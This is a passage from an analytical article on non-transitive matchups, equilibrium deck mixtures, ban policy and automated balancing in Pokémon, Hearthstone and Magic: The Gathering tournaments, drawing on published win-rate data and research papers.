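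A test may find no significant departure from a ranking because there are too few matches. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore assumes that the matchup table is not transitive and looks for evidence strong enough to reject that assumption. For every possible three-deck cycle, the test adds up the evidence from matchups whose results contradict the cycle. If even the smallest total exceeds 4.23, the test rules out all cycles at the 5% level.

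This standard is hard to meet. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, only A's win over C contradicts a cycle in which C beats A. If A wins an observed 55% of its matches against C, it takes about 420 matches to reach the required 4.23. If every favourite's true win rate is 55% and every pair plays 900 matches, the test would confirm a ranking of three decks about four times in five. With 15 decks, 91 matchups would have to pass at once, which would almost never happen. Toyoda also assumes that every pair plays the same number of matches, which is never true in card-game tables.

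### Errors that more matches don't fix

All these methods assume that each matchup has one fixed win rate, which more results would reveal. But win rates also depend on who is playing. Kastle (2012), in *Dissecting Data*, recalls a Magic teammate so skilled that he won playtest matchups his deck should have lost. In Hareruya's *How High is Mount Everest?*, a tournament player reports winning 65–70% of the time with a deck practised for years and about 60% with a new one. That gap is as large as many of the edges in the Pokémon table. Ramos and Soria calculate that Dragapult's true win rate could be 50% only if its players were lowering its win rate by at least 3.4 points in every matchup, and they think a uniform reduction of more than 5 points is unlikely at a large event.

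Skill that helps equally against every opponent acts like a higher rating. It doesn't change the product of the odds around a loop, so it can't explain the 4.8 in the Pokémon cycle, but it can reverse a close matchup and so create or remove a cycle. Skill that matters more in some matchups than others can also change the product. More matches between the same kinds of players would repeat either error, so we need to follow individual players across decks to correct it.

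Decks also change while the results come in. Hareruya reports that the Magic player Brad Nelson added one card to his Golos Ramp deck and did not lose a first game in mirror matches that week, until other players found better answers. Mason warns in *Lies to Make You Better at Magic* that by the time testers know whether a deck beats its target, the metagame has moved on two steps.

The same matchup can have very different win rates in two sets of results. At an event recorded by Limitless TCG, Gardevoir won 18 matches against Dragapult Dusknoir, lost 33 and tied 12, a win rate of 38% if ties count as half a win. In Ramos and Soria's data, its win rate was 64%. The margin of error for 63 matches is about ±11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The common opponents were different at the first event, and included Archaludon and Lugia Archeops. The deck lists had probably changed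 too.

Combining results from different periods can create a cycle that existed in none of them. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C in one month and C, A, B in the next. If B is popular only in the first month, most matches between B and C come from that month, and B leads C overall. If most matches between A and C come from the second month, C leads A. A beats B in both months, so the combined table shows a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

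Broad deck names cause a similar problem. Suppose archetype X has two equally common versions, and deck A beats deck B 55% of the time.

| Win rate (%) | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| X, version 1 | 80 | 55 |
| X, version 2 | 30 | 35 |
| X, both versions together | 55 | 45 |

When results are grouped by archetype name, X beats A, A beats B and B beats X, each 55% of the time. But if version 1 of X also beats version 2, the four lists can be ranked, with version 1 first, then A, B and version 2. More matches grouped the same way would still show the false cycle.

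Izzet Lessons, the most played deck at Magic World Championship 31 in December 2025, is a real example of an archetype with a large gap between versions. It won 57% of its matches against other decks. Karsten found that 15 of its 23 players had built it around the cards Artist's Talent and Monument to Endurance. Those 15 won 61% of their matches against the rest of the field, while the other eight won 47%. When the two versions met, the Monument version won seven matches and lost two.

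If the gap was real, a single win rate for Izzet Lessons would therefore have been misleading for both groups. The archetype's record against other decks was 65–49, and the two percentages imply that about 82 of those 114 matches belonged to the Monument version and 32 to the other. If the two versions were equally strong, a 14-point gap between samples that small would arise by chance about one time in six, and the Monument side would have a 7–2 record or better about 9% of the time. Skill could also explain part of the difference, since the Monument players included all of Team TCGplayer, among them the eventual champion, Seth Manfield.

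Splitting archetypes into versions makes the sample-size problem worse. If we divide each of 14 decks into two equally common versions, the number of matchups rises from 91 to 378. Each pair of versions from different archetypes gets a quarter of the matches, so its margin of error doubles. Ramos and Soria suggest a compromise called hierarchical modelling, which estimates a separate win rate for each version but also uses results from the rest of its archetype when the version has few of its own.

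## What do the matchup tables of real card games show?

The Pokémon win rates used so far come from Trainer Hill, a site that collects tournament results from the Limitless TCG platform. The 14 archetypes in Ramos and Soria's table made up 69.5% of all entries. Few published tables are this complete. Most reports on card games give each deck's overall win rate and a few matchups. Readers can see from these whether the popular decks win, but often can't find a cycle.

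### The equilibrium of 14 Pokémon decks

Each of the 14 decks has at least one losing matchup, so only a mixture is safe against every opponent. After the averaging step that removes the effect of ties, Ramos and Soria checked all 16,383 possible groups of decks and found only one that supports an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture. That group has seven decks, the most likely number when matchups are random, and leaves out Dragapult Dusknoir, the most played deck.

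The table below lists the seven decks and Dragapult. Shares and win rates refer only to the 14 modelled decks, so Dragapult's 15.5% of all entries becomes 22.3%. The last column comes from solving the game again for each of Ramos and Soria's 10,000 resampled tables.

| Deck | Share of modelled field (%) | Win rate against that field (%) | Equilibrium weight (%) | Resampled equilibria that include it (%) |
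|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimmsnarl Froslass | 7.3 | 52.7 | 34.3 | 96.5 |
| Raging Bolt Ogerpon | 4.7 | 47.9 | 29.4 | 98.3 |
| Charizard Noctowl | 6.2 | 45.7 | 10.2 | 79.5 |
| Mega Absol Box | 7.2 | 51.7 | 10.2 | 97.3 |
| Gholdengo Lunatone | 14.2 | 47.8 | 9.1 | 40.5 |
| Gardevoir | 6.6 | 49.9 | 4.3 | 42.2 |
| Alakazam Dudunsparce | 4.0 | 44.7 | 2.5 | 64.3 |
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 22.3 | 46.7 | 0 | 22.1 |

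A deck's weight in the mixture is a poor guide to its win rate against the actual field. Grimmsnarl has the largest weight and the highest win rate of all 14 decks, but Raging Bolt has nearly as much weight with an ordinary win rate. Raging Bolt gets that weight because it beats Mega Absol, Grimmsnarl's worst opponent among the leading decks. Alakazam is in the mixture despite having the lowest win rate.

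Dragapult would win 46.0% against the mixture. Grimmsnarl, which makes up a third of the mixture, beats it by 9.3 points. Dragapult is one of seven decks with no weight in the mixture, which together account for half of the entries in the modelled field.

A tie counts as only a third of a win for each player, so the average entry in Ramos and Soria's field wins 48.0%. That average is the right baseline, not 50%. Dragapult, whose low win rate they call a "popularity paradox", is 1.3 points below it, and Grimmsnarl is 4.7 points above it. The equilibrium mixture would have won 49.7% against the same field, so a player with a good forecast of the field would have done better to bring Grimmsnarl.

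The main features of the equilibrium are much more reliable than its details. Grimmsnarl, Mega Absol and Raging Bolt each appeared in more than 96% of the resampled equilibria, and Dragapult had no weight in 77.9%. But exactly the same set of decks recurred in only 2.1%, and Grimmsnarl's weight ranged from 0% to 48.4%. The treatment of ties also affects the result. The resampling started from the table before the averaging step. Gholdengo has no weight in the mixture that Ramos and Soria tested from that table, but it has 9.1% after averaging. Gardevoir Jellicent falls a single point short of entering the mixture.

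Ramos and Soria checked their calculations in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This exposed 14 errors during the work, 11 of them mistyped win rates. But the check can't show whether Trainer Hill's results are representative, since players may report selectively and online events may differ from those in person.

### A stronger cycle in the same table

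Ramos and Soria draw a diagram of four decks to illustrate how decks interact. Raging Bolt beats Mega Absol and Dragapult, Mega Absol beats Grimmsnarl, and Grimmsnarl beats Dragapult. All four results fit the ranking Raging Bolt, Mega Absol, Grimmsnarl, Dragapult, so they do not form a cycle.

Adding Gardevoir produces a real cycle. The paper doesn't print Gardevoir's win rate against Raging Bolt, but we can work it out from the equilibrium, because every deck in the mixture must break even against it:

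1. Gardevoir loses to Grimmsnarl by 9.6 points, Mega Absol by 7.8 and Charizard by 8.2. Weighted by their shares of the mixture, these losses cost it 4.9 points.
2. It beats Gholdengo by 2.6 points, which wins back 0.2.
3. The remaining 4.7 points must come almost entirely from Raging Bolt, which has a weight of 29.4%. Gardevoir's edge over Raging Bolt is therefore about 16 points.

This sum also leaves out the Alakazam matchup, but at a weight of 2.5% it could change the answer by only two or three points. As a check, the same method gives Raging Bolt an edge of about 18 points over Mega Absol, which agrees well with the 67.3% win rate in the paper.

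These results form a four-deck cycle:

- Raging Bolt beats Mega Absol by about 18 points.
- Mega Absol beats Grimmsnarl by 13.9.
- Grimmsnarl beats Gardevoir by 9.6.
- Gardevoir beats Raging Bolt by about 16.

The smallest edge in this four-deck cycle is larger than the smallest in the Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult cycle, which is 8.2 points. Mega Absol also beats Gardevoir directly, so Raging Bolt, Mega Absol and Gardevoir form a shorter cycle. If decks met in proportion to their shares, each of the four pairs played roughly 200 to 340 matches, which gives margins of error between 5 and 7 points. Every edge in the four-deck cycle is larger than its margin of error.

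All four of these decks are in the equilibrium mixture, but a deck can belong to a cycle and still be left out. Dragapult, for example, isn't in the mixture, although it belongs to the earlier cycle, where its best matchup is against Charizard. Grimmsnarl beats Charizard by 8 points and also beats Dragapult, so the mixture can counter Charizard without Dragapult.

### Hearthstone's ladder in 2020

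*Game Theory and Deck Choice* uses far more games, over 4.8 million. They were played between 20 April and 1 May 2020 on Hearthstone's ladder, the game's ranked online play, by European and American players in the top two ranks, Diamond and Legend. The matchup table has the 15 archetypes with the best overall win rates and an "Other" column for the remaining 30% or so of decks.

The article names one cycle, in which Face Hunter beats Galakrond Secret Rogue, which beats Dragon Hunter, which beats Face Hunter. Chance is hardly a concern with this much data, because two decks that each made up 3% of the field would have met about 8,600 times, giving a margin of error of about one percentage point.

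The larger risk is combining different groups of players. Face Hunter was far more popular in Diamond than in Legend, and the article merges both ranks and both regions into one table. As with results from different months, a merged table can show a cycle that did not exist in any of the groups.

The article then compares each deck's equilibrium weight with its actual share. Players used Tempo Demon Hunter, Galakrond Secret Rogue and Highlander Mage much more often than their equilibrium weights would imply, and Highlander Mage had almost no weight. The most underplayed decks were Murloc Paladin, Egg Warrior and Token Druid. The article therefore advises players to switch from overplayed decks to underplayed ones, which should do especially well against the decks in use.

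The Pokémon table shows why this advice can fail. Raging Bolt and Charizard are both underplayed by the same measure, but against the actual field Raging Bolt is only average and Charizard is below average.

The recommendations also depended on decks outside the top 15. In the first calculation, which left out the "Other" column, Egg Warrior was the deck to play most often. It did very well against the other leading decks and beat Tempo Demon Hunter, the most popular one, more than 60% of the time. But it won less than half of its games against the "Other" group, the second-worst result of any leading deck. It lost the top position once the calculation included that group.

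In the new equilibrium, the "Other" group has a weight of only 0.05%. It can still affect the result because a mixture with too much Egg Warrior would lose to the "Other" decks.

The article suggests that Murloc Paladin may have a large weight because it has the best results against the "Other" group. That is doubtful, since a group with a weight of 0.05% contributes almost nothing to any deck's average. Murloc Paladin's good results against some popular decks, which the article also mentions, are a more likely reason. Treating "Other" as a single strategy is also a problem, because a player has to choose one of its hundreds of decks, and some may be much better than the group's average.

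The Pokémon study has the same gap, since its 14 decks leave out 30.5% of entries. Ramos and Soria calculate that Dragapult would have to win at least 57.6% against the missing decks to reach 50% overall. To reach the average of 48.0%, it would need only about 51%, assuming ties are equally common against those decks. Established decks often do that well against fringe ones, so Dragapult may have been an average choice across the whole field.

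### Magic's Pro Tour in May 2026

Magic's professional events publish every deck's record, but the reports mention only a few matchups. Magic.gg's *Pro Tour Secrets of Strixhaven Standard Metagame Breakdown* lists the decks of all 325 players who competed in Las Vegas from 1 to 3 May. Of them, 99 (30.5%) played Izzet Prowess, a blue-red deck whose creatures benefit when its player casts low-mana spells. Another 62 played Mono-Green Landfall, whose creatures grow when its player puts lands onto the battlefield.

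Karsten (2026) reports in *Standard Win Rates and Lessons from Pro Tour Secrets of Strixhaven* that Prowess players won 262 matches and lost 268 against other decks, a win rate of 49.4%. None of them reached the top eight. Landfall decks won about 63% of their matches against Prowess and took four of the top eight places. Both finalists played Selesnya Landfall, the green-white version.

Prowess did much better against the rest of the field than its overall record suggests. If its players met other decks in proportion to their numbers, about 170 of those 530 matches were against Landfall. Prowess lost 63% of these 170, so it would have won about 55% of its other matches.

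A third group, the Rhythm decks, uses creatures to produce extra mana and then wins with one huge attack. Karsten considers them favourites against Landfall, both historically and in this event's results. So Rhythm beats Landfall, and Landfall beats Prowess. These matchups would form a cycle if Prowess beat Rhythm, but the published results don't show whether it does.

The closest Karsten comes is a comparison of two lists. He says that Koki Hara's Rhythm deck may be somewhat weaker against Prowess in the first game than a deck by Matt Nass's team. Hara's deck could still be favoured to beat Prowess, and the event had too few Rhythm players to settle the question. Only seven people brought Rhythm decks, and they played 52 matches against other archetypes. Around 16 of those would have been against Prowess, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

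Nass's deck, Selesnya Ouroboroid, may beat both Prowess and Landfall, in which case those three decks can be ranked. It shares many cards with a Rhythm deck, but the team moved cards that are good against Prowess from the sideboard to the main deck, and Karsten says it was also strong against Landfall. Its two players won 14 of 18 matches, the best record at the event, but the 95% interval for their win rate runs from 55% to 91%.

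The same decks had different results at events later that month. The figures below come from Karsten's Pro Tour report, Magic.gg's *Nineteen Standard Archetypes Deliver Players to the Pro Tour*, and Karsten's *Standard Developments at Six Regional Championships and Magic Spotlight* (2026). All exclude mirror matches and draws.

| | Pro Tour, 1–3 May | Four Regional Championships, 16–17 May | Seven later events |
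|---|---|---|---|
| Izzet Prowess, share of field (%) | 30.5 | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| Izzet Prowess, win rate (%) | 49.4 | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Selesnya Landfall, share of field (%) | 3.4 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| Selesnya Landfall, win rate (%) | 63.7 | 48.7 | 48.2 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of Selesnya Landfall, because its 102 matches at the Pro Tour give a win-rate interval of about 54% to 72%. The 11 players who played it there included both finalists, who were teammates, so some of its early success may have come from skill and preparation. The field had also changed, with Four-Color Control growing in popularity. Karsten explains that Selesnya's main advantage over the mono-green version is Erode, a card that destroys creatures, and that Four-Color Control usually plays no creatures. Mono-Green Landfall still won 55.9% of its matches at the later events.

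These later events also provide one of the best-supported matchups in Magic's 2026 results. Jeskai Lessons, a deck that barely existed a few weeks earlier, won 108 matches against Prowess and lost 70, a win rate of 61% with a margin of error of about 7 points. Prowess was still the most played deck at those events and one of the best-performing.

### The World Championship in November

The Magic World Championship had even less data for each matchup. According to Magic.gg's *Magic World Championship 32 Standard Metagame Breakdown*, its 128 players brought 29 archetypes, which make 406 possible pairs. The eight Standard rounds before the top eight allowed at most 512 matches. Even the two most popular decks, Boros Pixie and Selesnya Landfall, would have met only about 29 times, giving the matchup's win rate a margin of error of 18 percentage points. The tournament had too few matches per pair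 to confirm a cycle.

The event does show how hard it can be to forecast a field. A week earlier, Karsten had studied 1,810 decklists from three large events and expected most competitors to start from proven decks such as Mono-Green Landfall, Dimir Midrange and Jund Sacrifice. Only 23 players brought one of those three, while 24 brought Boros Pixie, which wasn't prominent a week earlier and uses a card from a set released that week. Players had to submit their decks one day after the set appeared on MTG Arena, an online version of Magic.

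Boros Pixie did well, unlike Prowess at the May Pro Tour, but the second most popular deck, Selesnya Landfall, had a losing record. Karsten notes in *Standard Win Rates and Lessons from Magic World Championship 32* that the top eight had eight different archetypes. The champion, Stefan Schütz, won all ten of his Standard matches with a creatureless control deck built around a card that had been available for about a week.

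### Do popular decks usually do badly?

The Magic events of 2026 don't show that the most popular deck is usually a poor choice, although Dragapult and the May Pro Tour might suggest it.

| Event | Most played deck | Share of field (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed | Simic Rhythm | 15.8 | 44.6 |
| Arena Championship 11 and two Regional Championships | Izzet Lessons | 11.0 | 54.0 |
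| Pro Tour Secrets of Strixhaven | Izzet Prowess | 30.5 | 49.4 |
| Four Regional Championships in May | Izzet Prowess | 18.1 | 52.8 |
| Seven later events | Izzet Prowess | 22.4 | 54.1 |
| World Championship 32 | Boros Pixie | 18.8 | 55.9 |

The second row comes from Magic.gg's *Standard Results from Arena Championship 11*, where the second most played deck, Mono-Green Landfall, also did well, winning 55.8% of its matches. The most played deck won more than half of its matches in four of the six rows, and both exceptions are Pro Tours.

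Preparation may explain the difference. Before the May Pro Tour, Magic.gg noted that competitors had come with targeted answers to Prowess, which everyone expected to be popular. Competitors at the earlier Pro Tour had likewise prepared for decks with Badgermole Cub. *Standard Win Rates and Lessons from Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed* (Karsten, 2026) reports that these decks, including Simic Rhythm, won only about 40% of their matches against decks without the card. Izzet Spellementals won 80% of its matches against Badgermole Cub decks and 63% against the rest of the field. By contrast, nobody had time to prepare for Boros Pixie at the World Championship.

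A deck's win rate also depends on the decks it faces. At the seven later events, decks that each had less than 1% of the field together made up 14.3% of entries and won only 42.3% of their matches. Established decks averaged about 51% because they gained from playing against these weaker decks, so Prowess's 54.1% is a little less impressive than it looks. Pro Tours probably have fewer weak entries, though they also have many experimental decks.

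### Why players bring decks that the equilibrium leaves out

Players often choose a deck before the evidence against it exists. The equilibrium for the Pokémon decks uses all three weeks of results, which someone entering an event in the first week couldn't have known. Prowess was likewise popular at the May Pro Tour because of its impressive win rate in earlier events. Copying a recently successful deck is sensible if the field stays the same, but it does badly if opponents have read the same results. Ramos and Soria mention herd behaviour as a possible reason for Dragapult's popularity but don't test it.

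Skill with a particular deck can also outweigh a poor average matchup. Azorius Prison went 28–33 at the May Pro Tour, but Zevin Faust reached the top eight with it and won all seven of his matches against Prowess. He had won 17 of 20 Standard matches with versions of the deck across two Pro Tours. Without his results, the other seven players won only about 20 of 51 matches. If Faust had relied on a table that averages all eight players, he would have avoided the deck that was right for him.

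The Pokémon gap is small enough for the same reasoning to apply. Grimmsnarl's expected win rate was six points higher than Dragapult's, and the tournament player quoted by Hareruya reported a win rate 5 to 10 points higher with a long-practised deck than with a new one. A Dragapult expert with a similar advantage would gain little or nothing by switching. That advantage can't explain why so many people learned Dragapult in the first place.

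Cost is a plausible reason on Hearthstone's ladder. *Game Theory and Deck Choice* notes that players there may not have enough dust, the currency for making cards, to build every top deck. Cost is a weaker explanation for Pro Tour competitors, who were playing for $500,000 in prizes.

Tournament incentives don't seem to favour Dragapult either. Ramos and Soria suggest that Swiss tournaments may justify some choices that look poor in a single match. But if we use their expected win rates and ignore the complications of ties, a Dragapult player would win at least six of eight rounds 10.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a Grimmsnarl player.

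The model's estimates for Dragapult may be too low if less experienced players chose it. If this lowered its results by about 1.7 points in each matchup against other decks, Dragapult was actually an average choice against the modelled field. If it lowered them by four points, Dragapult could break even against the equilibrium mixture. Both figures are within the five points that Ramos and Soria consider plausible. Matching Grimmsnarl would take 6.1 points, so the evidence that Dragapult was the weaker of the two decks is stronger than the evidence that it had no place in the mixture.

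## What happens when one deck does become best?

Some matchup tables do have an unbeaten deck. De Mesentier Silva and colleagues used a simple game-playing program to play 12 Hearthstone decks against one another, 10,000 games per pairing. One slow, defensive Paladin deck won between 51% and 93% of its games against each of the other 11.

The evidence from real tournaments is less complete. When Magic's publisher bans a card, it often cites the win rate and popularity of the deck that used the card, but not the deck's full set of matchups.

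### Dominant decks that had a counter

The clearest recent case in Magic is Izzet Cauldron, a blue-red deck from 2025 that combined the cards Vivi Ornitier and Agatha's Soul Cauldron. *Banned and Restricted November 10 2025*, the publisher's explanation of its bans, reports that the deck took at least five of the top eight places at each of three large Standard events and had "no clear angle of counterplay" (Klomparens, Klomparens et al., 2025). Star City Games' *Vivi Ornitier One Of Three Magic Cards Banned In Standard* reports that it made up more than half of the second day's field in Orlando and Baltimore.

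But Izzet Cauldron had a losing matchup. Wizards of the Coast's *Standard and Moving Ban Announcement*, published before the ban, says a new version of Mono-Red Aggro was beating it more than 60% of the time. Draftsim (2025) cites a figure of nearly 60% from Karsten's data. Izzet Cauldron won only one of the three events, and a faster Mono-Red deck won in Baltimore.

A deck can lead a format for months despite a bad matchup if it beats nearly everything else. Suppose Izzet Cauldron won 40% of its matches against Mono-Red and 60% against all other decks. Excluding mirror matches, it would still win 55% of the time if a quarter of its opponents played Mono-Red, and its win rate would drop to 50% only if half of them did.

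If Mono-Red also beat the other decks, it would become the best deck itself. Wizards of the Coast considered this possible because Mono-Red had a better win rate than Izzet Cauldron against the whole field on MTG Arena. By November, the designers had decided that Mono-Red did little to hold back Izzet Cauldron in tournaments, but they feared that it would take over once Izzet Cauldron was weakened. They therefore banned Vivi Ornitier and another card from Izzet Cauldron, along with Screaming Nemesis from Mono-Red.

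The next dominant deck was Selesnya Offense, a fast green-white deck built around Badgermole Cub, a creature that takes little mana to cast and produces extra mana. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026), in *Banned and Restricted August 10 2026*, report that it won over 57% of its matches on MTG Arena, the highest rate by a large margin, and was the second most played deck. They say that a deck's win rate normally falls as it becomes more popular, because players learn how to fight it, so a deck that is both popular and winning at a high rate threatens the format.

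Selesnya Offense is harder to judge because the designers acted before any high-level tournament had tested it. They argued that players had already had months to find answers because the deck evolved from a familiar strategy. But Karsten's July column had rated Izzet Spellementals the favourite against it, so Selesnya Offense may also have had a losing matchup.

Sometimes two decks dominate together. At Pro Tour Final Fantasy in June 2025, 140 players (42.3%) brought Izzet Prowess, according to Hipsters of the Coast's *Cori-Steel Cutter, Abuelo's Awakening, Monstrous Rage, and more Banned in Standard* (2025). Prowess and Mono-Red Aggro each took four of the top eight places. Star City Games' *Seven Cards Banned In Standard In Latest B&R Update* reports that the two decks together made up more than 53% of the field, which implies about 36 Mono-Red players. About one in nine Mono-Red players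 reached the top eight, compared with one in 35 Prowess players. Mono-Red may therefore have been the better choice, though eight places are too few to be sure.

### A leader that the publisher left alone

Mono-Green Landfall led Standard three weeks after the August 2026 bans. Karsten studied more than 400 successful decks from the second half of that month and gave Landfall 27.8% of the points in his ranking, which combines popularity with results. Dimir Midrange was second with 12.1%. Landfall had also used Badgermole Cub, but could easily replace it.

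Karsten thought that Izzet Spellementals, with 10.8% of the points, was slightly favoured against Landfall. Its card Sunderflock clears the opponent's creatures off the battlefield. Sunderflock had been even more powerful when it also removed lands that Badgermole Cub had turned into creatures, so the ban narrowed the deck's edge. He also suggested fast combination decks, aggressive decks with flying creatures, and control decks with many sweepers. Orzhov Life Gain had lost popularity because of its poor matchup against Landfall.

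These judgements don't form a cycle. Karsten also doubted that Dimir Midrange was well placed against either of the other two leading decks. If he was right, neither of the other two was favoured against Spellementals, even though Landfall had more than twice as many points as Spellementals.

Mono-Red had a larger edge against Izzet Cauldron than Landfall's best-known counter had against Landfall, so having a counter doesn't explain why the publisher banned cards from Cauldron and not from Landfall. Cauldron had kept its high share and strong results for months, while Landfall had only just taken the lead. Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026) for October lists no changes to Standard, and neither does the November one. By the World Championship in November, Boros Pixie was the most popular deck.

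The publisher had treated Badgermole Cub the same way earlier in the year. Decks with the card were popular at Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed but had a losing record against the rest of the field. Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted February 9 2026* (2026) calls this combination a clear sign that the metagame will keep changing. The publisher banned the card six months later, when a deck with it was both popular and winning.

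### What bans do to the evidence

Wizards of the Coast banned 13 cards from Standard in three announcements between June 2025 and August 2026. Bans like these remove key cards from dominant decks, so the metagame at a random time is less likely to have a dominant deck than one that players would reach without bans.

For example, suppose that half of all new metagames have a dominant deck and that bans end these after three months, while the others last nine months. A random month will then have a dominant deck only a quarter of the time. These lengths are invented but close to those in recent Standard, where Izzet Cauldron led for about three months and then nine months passed without a ban.

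Before release, designers test new cards against existing ones and weaken those that look too strong, so the dominant decks we know about are the ones that testing missed. Klomparens and colleagues admit they failed to find the interaction between Vivi Ornitier and Agatha's Soul Cauldron.

A format without bans won't necessarily end up with one best deck, and bans don't necessarily create cycles. If decks have a strict ranking, banning the best one only makes the second-best deck the new best. This is why Magic's designers often weaken the likely successors too. In August 2026, they banned one card each from Selesnya Offense, Izzet Prowess and Jeskai Lessons, the three most played decks in Standard. Landfall then took the lead, and it already had several possible counters.

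Sometimes the problem is a card that many decks share. Klomparens and Klomparens found The Fantasticar, a cheap and explosive card, in over a dozen archetypes in Legacy, a format that allows cards from nearly all of Magic's history. Those archetypes might have beaten one another in cycles, but players would still have had little choice but to play the card. The designers banned it partly because no one set of answers worked against every deck that used it.

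Other publishers also use bans to widen the choice of decks. In Netrunner, one player runs a corporation and the other a hacker who breaks into its servers. The game's publisher, Null Signal Games (2026), changed the ban list on 1 August to weaken two leading corporation decks, Jinteki glacier and Combo PD. It hoped hackers would then have to prepare for a wider range of opponents.

Publishers sometimes wait for players to solve the problem, with mixed results. Eldrazi Trudge, a new deck in Magic's Modern format, won 65% of its matches at a Pro Tour in the summer of 2026. In August, the publisher announced no changes to Modern because decks there often have one excellent weekend and then fade, and Trudge seemed to be settling into a healthy place. In November, it banned two cards from Modern's Eldrazi decks, including Malevolent Rumble. The Trudge list in the August announcement had included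 four copies of that card. *Latest Magic Banned And Restricted Announcement Strikes Multiple Cards* (Hall, 2026) quotes the publisher's view that keeping Malevolent Rumble would probably "lead to more bans down the road". The other card, Basking Broodscale, belonged to a different Eldrazi strategy, so Trudge may have faded as expected.

### Searching for balanced cards

In a digital game, the publisher can change a card's numbers instead of banning it. De Mesentier Silva and colleagues tested whether a program could find changes that would make every matchup even. Of their 12 Hearthstone decks, they chose three that formed a clear ranking. Paladin beat Warlock 74% of the time and Hunter 93%, and Warlock beat Hunter 96%.

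They measured balance with the score

F = √(4/3 · Σ (wᵢⱼ − 0.5)²)

where wᵢⱼ is the win rate of deck i against deck j and the sum covers the three matchups. With three decks, F is simply twice the typical distance from 50%. The original decks score 0.78, which means that a typical matchup is 39 points away from even.

The program used an evolutionary search, starting with 100 random sets of changes of up to three points to the cards' cost, attack and health. It kept the best-scoring sets, combined and altered them, and repeated this for 12 generations. The best set scored 0.0062, or about 0.3 points from even.

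That score is partly luck, because the program judged each set on only 100 games per matchup. If every matchup were exactly 50%, chance alone would usually produce a score of around 0.1. The search picked the lowest of many noisy scores, and when the researchers tested the same set again, it scored 0.063. At that score, a typical matchup is still only about three points from even, down from 39.

The best set changed the cards by a total of 402 points across 180 numbers, which the researchers thought would overwhelm designers and frustrate players. They then searched for a set that kept both the imbalance and the changes small, and found one with an imbalance score of 0.008 and 154 points of changes. That is still more than two points per card for the 64 different cards in the three decks.

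A designer who wants to weaken a strong deck can start by changing a few of its cards. The researchers raised the mana cost of each card in the best Paladin deck by one point, one card at a time, and replayed the deck's matchups. The deck's win rate tended to fall further when the changed card was one that players often won after drawing. The relationship was weak, and the researchers didn't claim it was statistically significant.

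All of these tests kept the deck lists fixed. Real players would respond to the changes by building new decks, which might bring back a dominant one.

### Setting a target table

Evening out every matchup is only one possible goal. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, let the designer choose any table of win rates and then search for rules that produce it:

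1. The designer writes down the target win rate for each matchup.
2. The program chooses values for the rules, such as each character's health and speed.
3. Computer players play every matchup many times under those rules.
4. The program compares the results with the target and uses all the results so far to choose the next values.

The test used a small game in which two robots fight on a grid. The game has three robots, and 16 numbers describe their abilities. The two targets were a game with every matchup even and a cycle in which each favourite wins 70% of the time.

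| Win rate (%) | Even target | Result | Cyclic target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 50 | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Nail against Saw | 50 | 36 | 70 | 64 |
| Torch against Nail | 50 | 52 | 70 | 69 |

The cycle came out close to its target, but one of the even matchups missed by 14 points. This doesn't show that cycles are easier to design, because the researchers ran only one search for each target and based each result on only 50 games. With 50 games, the margin of error for an even matchup is about 14 points. Each search took about 96 hours, even for such a small game.

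A game can also match its target win rates and still play badly. In the even version, every robot died after one or two hits, so fights were very short. Saw's special attack, which the designers had meant to be occasional, was active almost all the time.

### Even matchups or strong counters?

If every matchup is 50%, deck choice has no effect on a player's chances. Players don't lose because of unlucky pairings or gain by predicting the field. If one deck becomes too popular, the others don't do any better against the field.

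In a cycle, the deck that counters an overplayed deck wins more often. The table below compares cycles of different strengths, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same edge. The second column shows C's win rate when 60% of the field plays A and the rest is split evenly between B and C. The last column shows how the equilibrium changes if A gains one percentage point against both other decks.

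| Each favourite's edge | C's win rate against 60% A | New equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 5 points | 52% | 33%, 27%, 40% |
| 20 points | 58% | 33%, 32%, 35% |

The first row shows the main weakness of perfectly even matchups. A one-point mistake makes A unbeaten, and the safest choice is to play only A. With a 5-point cycle, the same mistake leaves all three decks in the mixture. Klomparens and colleagues say that some misjudgment of a new card's power is inevitable, so designers need a metagame that can absorb small errors.

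The drawback of a cycle is that more matches are lopsided. In an evenly split field with a 20-point cycle, two thirds of matches have a 70% favourite, or a 78% favourite if the match is best of three. In an eight-round tournament, a player would expect about five such matches and be the underdog in half of them.

Magic's designers have objected to matchups like these. Wolf (2025), in *Vivi Axed In Standard*, reports that the designer Gavin Verhey gave the "unfun play pattern and polarity" of High Tide decks as a reason for banning High Tide from Pauper, a format for common cards. Players use "polarity" to mean lopsided matchups. The August 2026 announcement accepts Modern's polar matchups because they make every deck beatable. But it warns that Neoform, a Modern deck that can win on the second turn, could make the format worse if it regularly reached 10% of the field.

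De Mesentier Silva and colleagues wrote that a good metagame would have some cycles. As a general rule, they suggested aiming for an average win rate of 50% for each deck, rather than 50% in every matchup. If every deck averages 50% against an equal mix of all the decks, that mix is an equilibrium, so all of them are worth playing. Individual matchups can still be as lopsided as the designer allows.

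The game designer Gutschera has argued that some cards should be weak, because players enjoy working out which ones are good. Only the worthwhile options need to be balanced against each other, so a designer doesn't have to strengthen every weak deck as long as enough good ones remain.

Klomparens and colleagues want strong decks to have strong counterplay, which can come from individual cards or other decks. Mono-Red's opponents, for example, could usually gain life or block with large creatures, but Screaming Nemesis made both answers ineffective. Answers that fit into many decks let players improve a bad matchup without switching decks.

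Relying on counter-decks alone can narrow a format. In November 2025, Magic's designers found that too much of the Pioneer format consisted of Mono-Red Aggro and decks built to beat it, yet Mono-Red still had the highest win rate by a substantial margin. They banned Heartfire Hero, one of its early creatures, to reduce the pressure on opponents to have an answer on the first turn.

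## Do populations of players and organisms really go round in cycles?

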